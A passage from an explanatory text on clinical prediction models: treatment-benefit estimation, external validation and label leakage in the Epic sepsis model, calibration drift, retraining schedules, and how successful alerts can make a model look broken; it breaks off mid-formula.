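The alternative is to rank patients by their estimated treatment benefit. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa tested this in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach in blood pressure management* (2023). They used data on 10,672 people from two trials that randomly assigned participants to a systolic blood pressure target below 120 or below 140 mmHg.

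Their method, a causal forest, builds thousands of decision trees that group people for whom treatment makes a similar difference, whereas an ordinary random forest groups people with similar outcomes. It compares treated and untreated people within each group, then averages the results across the trees to estimate how much intensive treatment would change a given person's risk of a cardiovascular event within three years.

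As described earlier, the average benefit in this analysis was 1.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 2.84) for people with a pressure of at least 130 and 9.36 points (8.33 to 10.44) for people with an estimated benefit above zero. The results were similar when the researchers applied their estimates to 14,575 adults from US national health surveys.

The gap is suspiciously large. According to the same paper, 78.9% of people with a pressure of at least 130 benefited from intensive treatment. If they gained about 9.36 points on average, the other 21.1% must have lost an average of about 27 points to bring the overall average down to 1.65. It is hard to believe that lowering blood pressure gives more than a quarter of any large group a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event within three years. The direction of the result may well be right, but 9.36 is probably too high.

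Estimates of individual benefit are prone to this kind of error. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so researchers have to compare small groups of similar people. If a group contains 100 treated and 100 untreated people, and about 7% have an event, the estimated benefit has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is four times the average effect in the blood pressure trials.

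Selecting patients by such noisy estimates also exaggerates the gain. Suppose treatment helps everyone equally, by 1.65 points, so there is nothing to gain from choosing among patients. Estimates from groups of this size would still vary widely. About two-thirds would be above zero, and these would average about 3.6 points, more than double the true benefit. Developers can reduce the problem by forming the groups with one set of data and measuring the effects with another, but the convincing test is a new trial that compares the two ways of choosing patients. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa also say their approach needs further validation.

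Newer studies have looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Inoue describes a re-analysis of a randomised study in Oregon, where Medicaid coverage had no clear effect on average blood pressure. A causal forest identified a group whose blood pressure did improve, and these people had previously spent little or nothing on health care. A programme that enrols people by predicted cost would rank them last. For depression, the result was closer to the usual assumption, since older people with extensive health problems gained the most.

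In British and Japanese biobanks, people with a high genetic risk of heart and metabolic disease did not generally have more to gain from avoiding obesity or smoking. In most analyses, the link between genetic risk and benefit was weak or negative. But the data were observational, and Inoue notes that estimates of individual benefit depend on causal assumptions, which are much harder to defend without randomisation. The Washington State Medicaid programme remains a rare example of the approach in use.

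### When predicting death is enough

Some decisions don't require an estimate of how treatment changes the predicted outcome. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with a leader who considers a rain dance to end a drought. The first needs only a forecast of rain. The second needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Write X for the decision, Y for the outcome and π for the payoff. The effect of the decision on the payoff is

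dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X).

The first term is the direct value of the decision, which depends on Y. For example, an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains. The second term is the value of changing Y. This is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the weather, so a good forecast is enough to decide whether to carry one. A rain dance has no direct value, so its value depends entirely on the second term. Preventing emergency admissions is like the rain dance, because the extra care is meant to change the outcome that PRISM predicts.

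Their medical example of an umbrella problem is hip and knee replacement for osteoarthritis. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within a year gets the pain and little of the benefit. The surgery has little effect on whether a patient dies later that year, so the decision needs only a forecast of death. The researchers excluded deaths in the first month, which the operation itself might have caused.

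The study used Medicare claims for 98,090 people who had a hip or knee replacement in 2010. Of these, 4.2% died between 1 and 12 months afterwards, which suggests that few operations were futile. But a model with 3,305 variables could identify a group at much higher risk. In the test data, 24% of the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk died in that period. For the top 1%, the paper's table gives 43.5%, but its text gives 56%.

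The researchers then simulated reallocating operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to eligible patients of average risk who had not had surgery. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million to people who would live long enough to benefit.

The argument also requires that the riskiest patients would not benefit more than others from surgery while they are alive. Kleinberg and colleagues checked that these patients had not had more physiotherapy, joint injections or doctor's visits for joint pain than others. This is reasonable but indirect evidence, because it measures how much treatment people had sought for their pain, not how much surgery would relieve it. Some of the operations may also have been for fractures, which cannot wait. The patients who would take the freed places had not had surgery, perhaps because a surgeon saw a reason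 against it that does not appear in insurance claims.

A prediction of death can be enough to identify poor candidates for joint replacement, even if it is wrong for most of the people identified. In the simulation, 38,533 people who would have survived the year had their operations postponed, more than three for every futile operation avoided.

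## The Epic sepsis model across hospitals

Kleinberg and colleagues built and tested their model for predicting death on patients from the same Medicare data. Hospitals more often get a model that a company built on other hospitals' patients, as hundreds of US hospitals did with the Epic Sepsis Model. In independent tests, the first version was much worse at ranking patients by risk than Epic had reported, and much of its apparent accuracy came from data recorded after doctors had begun to act. A second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients, does better but still produces many false alarms.

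Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Early antibiotics and intravenous fluids are associated with fewer deaths, so a few hours' warning could be valuable.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which keeps its weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. It turns data from the patient's record, including any antibiotics, into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic built it on 405,000 patient encounters.

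More than half of US hospitals and health systems already used Epic's software, so the model was easy to adopt. Epic told its customers that the model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in the company's own tests. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients.

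### The Michigan test

In June 2021, a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published an external validation of the model, which tested it on patients from a hospital that had not supplied its training data. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

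The table shows the results at the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6. Some counts come from *External validation shows Epic Sepsis Model is a poor predictor of sepsis* (Dai and Pratte, 2021), and the rest are calculated from them by subtraction.

| Hospitalisations | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached the threshold | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below it | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
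| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 12% developed sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The risk of sepsis was 6.6% across all hospitalisations and 5.4% among patients below the threshold, so an alert gave doctors little new information. The alert's AUROC was about 0.58 when treated as a yes-or-no test.

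Of the patients below the threshold, 95% did not develop sepsis. This is only slightly better than the 93% a hospital would have got right by assuming that nobody would develop sepsis. The study also found that the model was poorly calibrated.

Epic objected that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. Lowering any threshold does this, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases at the team's threshold, and a higher one would have missed even more. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Kamran and colleagues add that Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

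The disagreement over how to define sepsis is more substantial. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

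Epic's target variable was therefore a proxy for sepsis, covering only cases that doctors had recognised and hospitals had billed for. Billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. If doctors miss a case and nobody bills for it, the patient appears in the training data as not having sepsis. The larger problem is timing, because a model that predicts when doctors will act may give them little new information.

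Epic also disputed that the model was secret, saying that customers could see the full formula and the list of inputs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. That access lets hospitals inspect the model but doesn't extend to outside researchers.

### Could successful treatment explain the low AUROC?

Successful treatment of high-risk patients can lower a model's AUROC. Patients who avoided sepsis because of an alert would count as false alarms, so the low AUROC at Michigan might be a sign that the alerts helped prevent sepsis.

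The Michigan team avoided most of this problem by excluding hospitalisations that were eligible for alerts. Kamran and colleagues later studied the same hospital without this exclusion and found an AUROC of 0.62, close to the earlier 0.63. If alerts had prevented many cases, the second AUROC should have been clearly lower. The two studies covered different periods and used somewhat different definitions, so the comparison is not exact, but it does not suggest that alerts prevented many cases.

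Excluding alerts does not remove the effect of ordinary care. Doctors treat patients who look ill whether or not software prompts them, and some of those patients would otherwise have developed sepsis. Suppose such treatment had prevented half of the cases among patients whose score reached the threshold. Without treatment, there would have been 1,686 cases in that group instead of 843, and the model's sensitivity would have been 50% instead of 33%. It would still have missed the other 1,709 cases. The model would have high sensitivity only if successful treatment were remarkably common and concentrated among high-scoring patients.

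Alerts can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. Many research definitions count a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered cultures, which are laboratory tests for infection, and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompts both can turn a borderline patient into a recorded case, so the prediction counts as correct even though the patient's health hasn't changed.

### Predicting what doctors already suspect

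Doctors usually act before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. They order cultures, measure lactate (a substance in the blood that can rise when organs are short of oxygen) or start antibiotics. A model can then use the records of these orders. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the outcome that would not be available when the prediction was needed.

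In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis. Doctors have already started antibiotics for 8 of them and for 10 of the other 90. A model that flags everyone on antibiotics has a true-positive rate of 80%, a false-positive rate of 11% and an AUROC of 0.84. But it flags only patients doctors are already treating, and it misses the two untreated patients with sepsis, who most need attention.

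Kamran and colleagues tested how much of the Epic model's accuracy came from this kind of information. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They took each hospitalisation's highest score before a cut-off and compared three cut-offs.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
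| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient had developed sepsis, so its high AUROC has no clinical value. The last row includes only scores from before any order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. At that stage the model ranked patients no better than chance. Of the patients it flagged, 5% developed sepsis, about the same rate as among all patients.

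In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The lactate test was most often the first. The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when the researchers counted only the scores from before the blood culture order. It barely fell, to 0.61, when they used the fluid order instead. Doctors may order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, which fits the explanation that the model depended on their suspicion.

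Earlier scores are also based on less data, so leakage may not explain the whole fall. The typical septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when treatment began, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. Roughly three-fifths of the Epic model's drop could therefore be due to the difficulty of predicting earlier, and the rest to its use of doctors' decisions.

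The method may also slightly understate both models' performance. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, whereas the typical patient without it stayed for 86 hours and had far more chances to reach a high score. This could help explain an AUROC below 0.5. It doesn't make the alert more useful, though, because staff would see those later false alarms too.

### The second version

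Epic released a new model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and its target is a research definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still used the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version in four health systems after each had adjusted it to local data. They also ran the old version silently on the same 227,091 encounters, so both versions were compared using the same patients and definitions. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

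It also seems to depend less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When the researchers moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Among the cases it caught, the median warning time before doctors acted ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across sites.

A second study supports this less clearly than its conclusion suggests. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in the north-eastern United States. They report no significant loss of accuracy when they used only predictions made before doctors recognised sepsis. But for the Sepsis-3 definition, they had already set the start of sepsis at the first culture or antibiotic order, so removing predictions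 made after those orders could hardly change the result.

The lactate test, which used only scores from before the first lactate order, is more informative. It reduced the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. Leakage could explain the drop, but so could a change in the patients. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) rose from 0.24 to 0.38. AUPRC summarises the positive predictive value across levels of sensitivity and is higher when a condition is common, so the rise would make sense if the remaining patients were sicker and harder to tell apart. Even so, the AUROC of 0.75 is much better than the old model's 0.47.

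### Why results differ between hospitals

The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study used the same software and the same definition of sepsis, but their results varied considerably.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Cases starting in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
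| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. At Michigan, for example, a threshold of 37 would have caught far fewer than 60% of sepsis cases.

Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral hospitals, which treat more complicated illnesses, and had the lowest AUROCs. An earlier study of the first version, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found a similar pattern at nine hospitals. Across more than 800,000 encounters from 2020 to mid-2022, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that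 these models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of characteristics that tend to occur together.

The mix of patients affects the AUROC even if the model works the same way for each of them. Suppose a model ranks a septic patient above a non-septic inpatient 75% of the time, and above someone who visits the emergency department and goes home 95% of the time. The AUROC is 0.85 if half the non-septic patients in a study are inpatients, and 0.91 if only a fifth are.

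In Dutta and colleagues' data, the second version's AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all encounters, 68% of which were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, it was 0.75. The Michigan studies of the first version covered hospitalised patients, so comparing their AUROCs directly with 0.89 would exaggerate the improvement.

How often sepsis occurs separately affects the proportion of alerts that are false. If a model flags 60% of patients who develop sepsis and 10% of those who don't, 11% of its alerts are correct at a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis, and 31% are correct at one where 7% do. A hospital where sepsis is more common can therefore have a lower AUROC but fewer false alarms for each true one.

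The definition of sepsis also changes the result. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to the same scores. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospitals, requires signs of inflammation and organ failure. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event focuses on patients with organ failure who received sustained antibiotic treatment.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Flagged patients with sepsis | Median warning |
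|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The last two columns use thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity. The model has the highest AUROC under SEP-1 but the fewest false alarms under Sepsis-3, partly because more than twice as many patients meet the Sepsis-3 definition. A vendor and a hospital could report very different accuracy for the same model without either making a mistake.

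Hospitals also order tests at different times. Epic advises against relying on the new version's scores in the first hour unless the patient has a complete blood count, a routine blood test. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without one, so the published AUROCs don't include them. These patients, whom the alert could not have helped, made up 10% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

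Even within one hospital, how strongly a measurement is associated with sepsis can vary between departments. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that 95.1% of the clinical variables it examined had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Some of this gap may reflect differences in patient numbers, since small associations are easier to detect in large groups. Lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine departments.

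*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the first version detected 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, and that 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes. Emergency departments usually have many low-risk patients, who are easy to rank, but doctors there also start investigating almost immediately, which leaves a model that depends on test results little time to give a useful warning.

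### Putting the loss of accuracy in context

A 2026 meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 22 studies of Epic's tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The pooled AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Epic's own confidence interval was entirely above this range.

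The sepsis estimate comes from only three studies, although they included 922,754 patients. Their results varied widely, and at least 93% of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. A hospital's own AUROC could therefore be well above or below the estimate of 0.65. Epic replied that the studies mostly concerned its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. That is a fair objection to applying the estimate to the second version, but many organisations were still using the first.

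Models normally lose some accuracy when they move to a new hospital. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 had tested their model at another hospital, where the AUROC was on average 0.037 lower (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). The changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, and about half the studies had a loss of more than 0.05.

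This average may not apply widely, because 83% of the externally tested studies used one or both of the same two public US databases. Still, the Epic model's fall from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 is several times larger. The change of hospital probably explains only part of this fall. Kamran and colleagues changed the AUROC by 0.25 at a single hospital by excluding scores calculated after patients met the sepsis criteria. Hospitals comparing a vendor's figures with their own need to know which predictions each test included, as well as where the patients came from.

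### Is Duke's Sepsis Watch more accurate?

Sepsis Watch, a neural network developed by Duke University's health system, appears to have moved to new hospitals without such a loss. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960.

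Comparing these figures with the first Epic model's much lower 0.63 is misleading. The Summa patients were all in emergency departments, where many people have a low risk, while the Michigan patients were inpatients. Duke's developers also defined sepsis differently, requiring at least two signs of inflammation, an order for a blood culture and a sign of organ failure. This definition resembles SEP-1, which gave the second Epic model its highest AUROC, 0.94.

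Sepsis Watch has no clear advantage in AUPRC either. Its AUPRC was 0.177 to 0.252 at Summa, while the second Epic model's was 0.16 under SEP-1 and 0.24 under Sepsis-3. These numbers are only roughly comparable because AUPRC depends on how common sepsis is.

The Summa result is good evidence that a sepsis model can stay accurate in a different organisation, and that the first Epic model's failure was not inevitable. It doesn't show that Sepsis Watch would beat the second Epic model. To test that, researchers would have to run both on the same patients, use the same definition of sepsis, and exclude predictions made after doctors had acted. The exclusion matters because a definition that requires a blood culture counts only patients whom a doctor already suspected of having an infection.

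### False alarms and the effect on care

The second version has a higher AUROC but still produces many false alarms. At the balanced threshold for Sepsis-3, it flagged about 42,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, 21% of the total, and about 4,800 of those involved sepsis. Fewer than half of the flagged patients had sepsis, however high Dutta and colleagues set the threshold.

Counting one result per patient also leaves out much of the work that alerts create for staff. The software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and an alert is most useful shortly before sepsis develops. In Wong and colleagues' study, staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

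*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared both ways of counting at three hospitals near Boston, using a copy of the second version without local retraining. Judging each hospitalisation by its highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

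Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a few hours after the first, and in their simulation an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later developed sepsis often had an early false alarm, which silenced the alert that would have come at the right time. A hospital that silences alerts therefore needs to test the score and the silencing rule together, because the accuracy of the score alone no longer reflects the accuracy of the alerts staff see.

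The evidence on whether the model improves care is mixed. Epic defended the first version by citing a study of 11,500 patients that linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among people with sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the model did not get antibiotics to patients sooner.

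The most impressive result comes from a before-after study by Cull and colleagues, which found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. Dutta and colleagues warn that this study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who look harder for sepsis may record more mild cases. This could lower the death rate without saving anyone. For example, a hospital might have 100 severe cases a year, 20 of them fatal. If, after a campaign, staff also recorded 50 mild cases, one of them fatal, the death rate would fall from 20% to 14% and the odds of death by about 35%.

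The two large studies of the second version don't settle the question. Dutta and colleagues hid the scores from clinicians, so the model could not have affected care. Wong and colleagues measured predictions immediately after each hospital switched versions, and did not design their study to detect a change in deaths or to show how long the new model would stay accurate.

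## Kidney injury models that lost calibration over time

When a hospital tests a sepsis model on its own patients, it learns how well the model worked during the test. Patients, treatments and record-keeping then change over time, while the model's weights stay the same. Predicted risk increasingly differs from observed risk as a result, which researchers call calibration drift. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) measured this drift over nine years in US veterans' hospitals.

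The usual fix is to retrain the model on recent patients, which works well when calibration drifted for reasons unrelated to the model. But retraining can be dangerous when the model itself caused the drift, because patients who avoided kidney injury thanks to an alert look the same in the new data as patients who were never at risk.

### Nine years in the veterans' hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that many patients develop while in hospital for something else. Davis and colleagues used all the 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals to build seven models of a patient's risk of developing it. The models used different methods, including logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. The researchers then tested the unchanged models on each of the next nine years of admissions.

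All seven models kept their discrimination, with an AUROC that stayed at roughly 0.75, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023). But they increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury. Over the same period, the share of patients who developed one fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%.

A model that kept predicting an average risk of 7.7% would have overestimated the risk by about a quarter by the end. The patients were also getting older, and more had a history of cancer or diabetes, which would normally raise a model's predictions. The models were therefore probably predicting more injuries while fewer happened.

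The random forest and the neural network drifted least. Their overestimates stayed small and stable, while those of the regression models grew. Davis and colleagues linked the general overestimation to the falling rate of kidney injury, and the differences between methods to changes in how strongly the models' inputs were associated with injury.

Machine learning models don't always keep their calibration better than regression models. The same team also studied models that predict death within 30 days of admission, in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018). Davis's thesis on both sets of models, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), reports that one type of logistic regression, which penalises large weights, drifted about as little as the random forest in predicting these deaths. *From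 Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of readmissions to 38 Japanese hospitals in which logistic regression kept its calibration slope close to the ideal in later years. The random forest's slope was further off, and neural networks underestimated the risk of the highest-risk patients. That study covered only a few years, so it may have missed slow changes like those that affected the VA's regression models.

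Drift can be much larger than it was in the VA. EuroSCORE predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery, and researchers compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the model predicted 7.6%. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 without getting steadily worse. Van Calster and colleagues report one explanation from the study, which is that surgery and aftercare had improved, so surgeons may have become more willing to operate on high-risk patients. The model's predictions rose because the patients were sicker, but its weights still reflected a time when surgery was more dangerous.

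### Why calibration drifts and how to correct it

These examples involve three kinds of change, and each calls for a different repair.

The simplest cause of lost calibration is a change in the event rate. If better care makes kidney injury less common among all kinds of patients, every prediction will be too high, but the model will still rank patients correctly by risk.

A change in case mix, meaning the types of patients a hospital treats, need not cause miscalibration. Suppose a model correctly gives younger patients a 5% risk and older patients 15%. If more older patients arrive, the average prediction and the injury rate rise together. Problems appear when a group the model never predicted well becomes more common. A regression that models the effect of age as a straight line may fit most patients well but fit 90-year-olds badly, and the error will go unnoticed until the hospital treats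 many of them.

The third change is in how the inputs relate to the outcome. For example, a drug that used to damage kidneys may become safer because doctors now give it with extra fluids. The model's weight for that drug is then too high, while its other weights may still be right.

Developers can correct the first problem without rebuilding the model. The log-odds of a risk p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Recalibration takes the model's old predictions and recent outcomes and fits

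new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

The intercept, a, moves all predictions up or down, and the slope, b, spreads them out or pulls them together. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A negative intercept with a slope of 1 means the model has been overestimating risk. A slope below 1 means its predictions are too extreme. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, a prediction of 90% becomes 75%, and one of 10% becomes 25%.

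If nothing else changed, the fall in kidney injuries from 7.7% to 6.2% corresponds to a recalibration intercept of about −0.23, which would lower a predicted risk of 20% to about 16.5%. Recalibration with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. It can't correct the weight the model gives to a single drug. Developers have to refit the model to do that, and refitting takes more data.

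When the event rate changed in a simulation, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that the intercept of a model that nobody updated moved further from zero at each check, but its slope stayed within 0.02 of 1 and its ranking was as good as that of the updated models. When the event rate was constant, the updated models had intercepts and slopes further from their ideal values than the model left alone, presumably because each update also fitted some chance variation. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked better than the other strategies it tried. Davis and colleagues recommend updating when a model starts to drift quickly, and not only at fixed intervals of a year or two.

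### Retraining in a children's emergency department

How often a model needs retraining depends on how quickly its surroundings change. Williams, Sinha and colleagues tested this in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026), using 409,307 visits to the emergency department of Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. Their model used information nurses record on arrival, including free-text notes, to predict which children the hospital would admit (about 20%). They trained it on the first year of data, then ran it through the next five years in order, as if it were in use. They compared nine retraining schedules with no retraining.

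The study aimed to forecast how many beds the hospital would need, so it added up the predicted probabilities for each day's patients and compared the total with the number of admissions.

| Retraining schedule | AUROC | Average bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

Retraining every three years gave the same AUROC as retraining every week, but more than twice the bed error. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have seen no reason to retrain more often. Monthly and weekly retraining did not differ statistically on either measure.

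The average error of the model that the researchers never retrained rose from 2.7 beds in 2019 to 10.6 beds in 2024, with most of the increase in the later years. The weekly model's error fell to 1.8 beds over the same period. The data began to change sharply in January 2022, around the time of Western Australia's largest wave of COVID-19.

The study also reports the Brier score, which is the average of

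(predicted probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a child who was admitted and 0 for one who was not. Lower is better, and a model that gave every child a 20.2% chance would score 0.161. Over the five years, the Brier score was 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 with none. The calibration intercept was 0.034 with weekly retraining and 0.321 with none. An intercept of 0.321 means that the odds of admission were nearly 40% higher than predicted, so a child with a predicted chance of 20% really had a chance of about 26%. The VA models had drifted in the opposite direction, towards overestimating risk.

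The difference in Brier scores looks small because most of the score comes from uncertainty about each child's outcome. An error of 10.6 beds among about 185 children a day is less than 6 percentage points per child, which adds only about 0.003 to the Brier score when squared. But when every prediction is too low, the errors add up and leave the hospital about ten beds short.

The bed errors look too small to be daily errors. Even perfectly calibrated predictions with a Brier score of 0.113 would be wrong by about 3.7 admissions on an average day, because chance affects which children need a bed. The researchers may have let overestimates and underestimates cancel out within each week before measuring the error. The comparison between schedules should still hold, since they measured every schedule the same way.

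Retraining was safe in this study because the predictions were meant for planning beds, not for influencing whether a doctor admitted a particular child. That reason doesn't apply to most of the models in earlier sections. The study also used past records, so no prediction could have changed an outcome.

### How a successful alert makes its model look broken

An alert is supposed to change outcomes. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that when staff respond to a model's predictions, the data the model later produces may change too. The model will seem to get worse faster if it and the treatment work better.

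In an invented example, a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of death for half of 1,000 patients and a 10% risk for the other half. The hospital sets an alert threshold of 20% and gives flagged patients a treatment that lowers their risk from 40% to 15%. A year later, the developers retrain the model on the latest patients. The table shows what happens to each year's 1,000 patients.

| | Before the alerts | Original model in use | Retrained model in use |
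|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, high-risk half | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| Does an alert lead to treatment? | No | Yes | No |
| Actual risk, high-risk half | 40% | 15% | 40% |
| Deaths among all 1,000 patients | 250 | 125 | 250 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The alerts halve the number of deaths, but by both standard measures the model now looks broken. Its AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.56, and it predicts 40% for a group in which 15% die. (In the radiotherapy example, the opposite happened, and a harmful model's AUROC rose.)

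The retrained model predicts a 15% risk for these patients. That is accurate for patients who get the treatment, but it is below the threshold, so the alerts and the treatment stop, and 125 more people die each year. The AUROC then returns to 0.70, and a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that retraining had repaired the model. Recalibrating the intercept and slope would do the same harm as retraining.

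A hospital can't recognise this situation from the pattern of drift alone. The VA models also increasingly overestimated risk as the event rate fell, but they can't have caused the fall, because the researchers tested them on past records. If a hospital had been using such a model to protect patients' kidneys, the same drift could have occurred because the alerts were preventing kidney injuries.

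### What happens after repeated retraining

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out the mathematics of replacing a model again and again in this way, which they call naive updating. Write X for a patient's features and Y for the outcome. The first model estimates

E[Y | X],

the average outcome for patients with those features when nobody has a score. The second model estimates

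E[Y | X, do(first model)],

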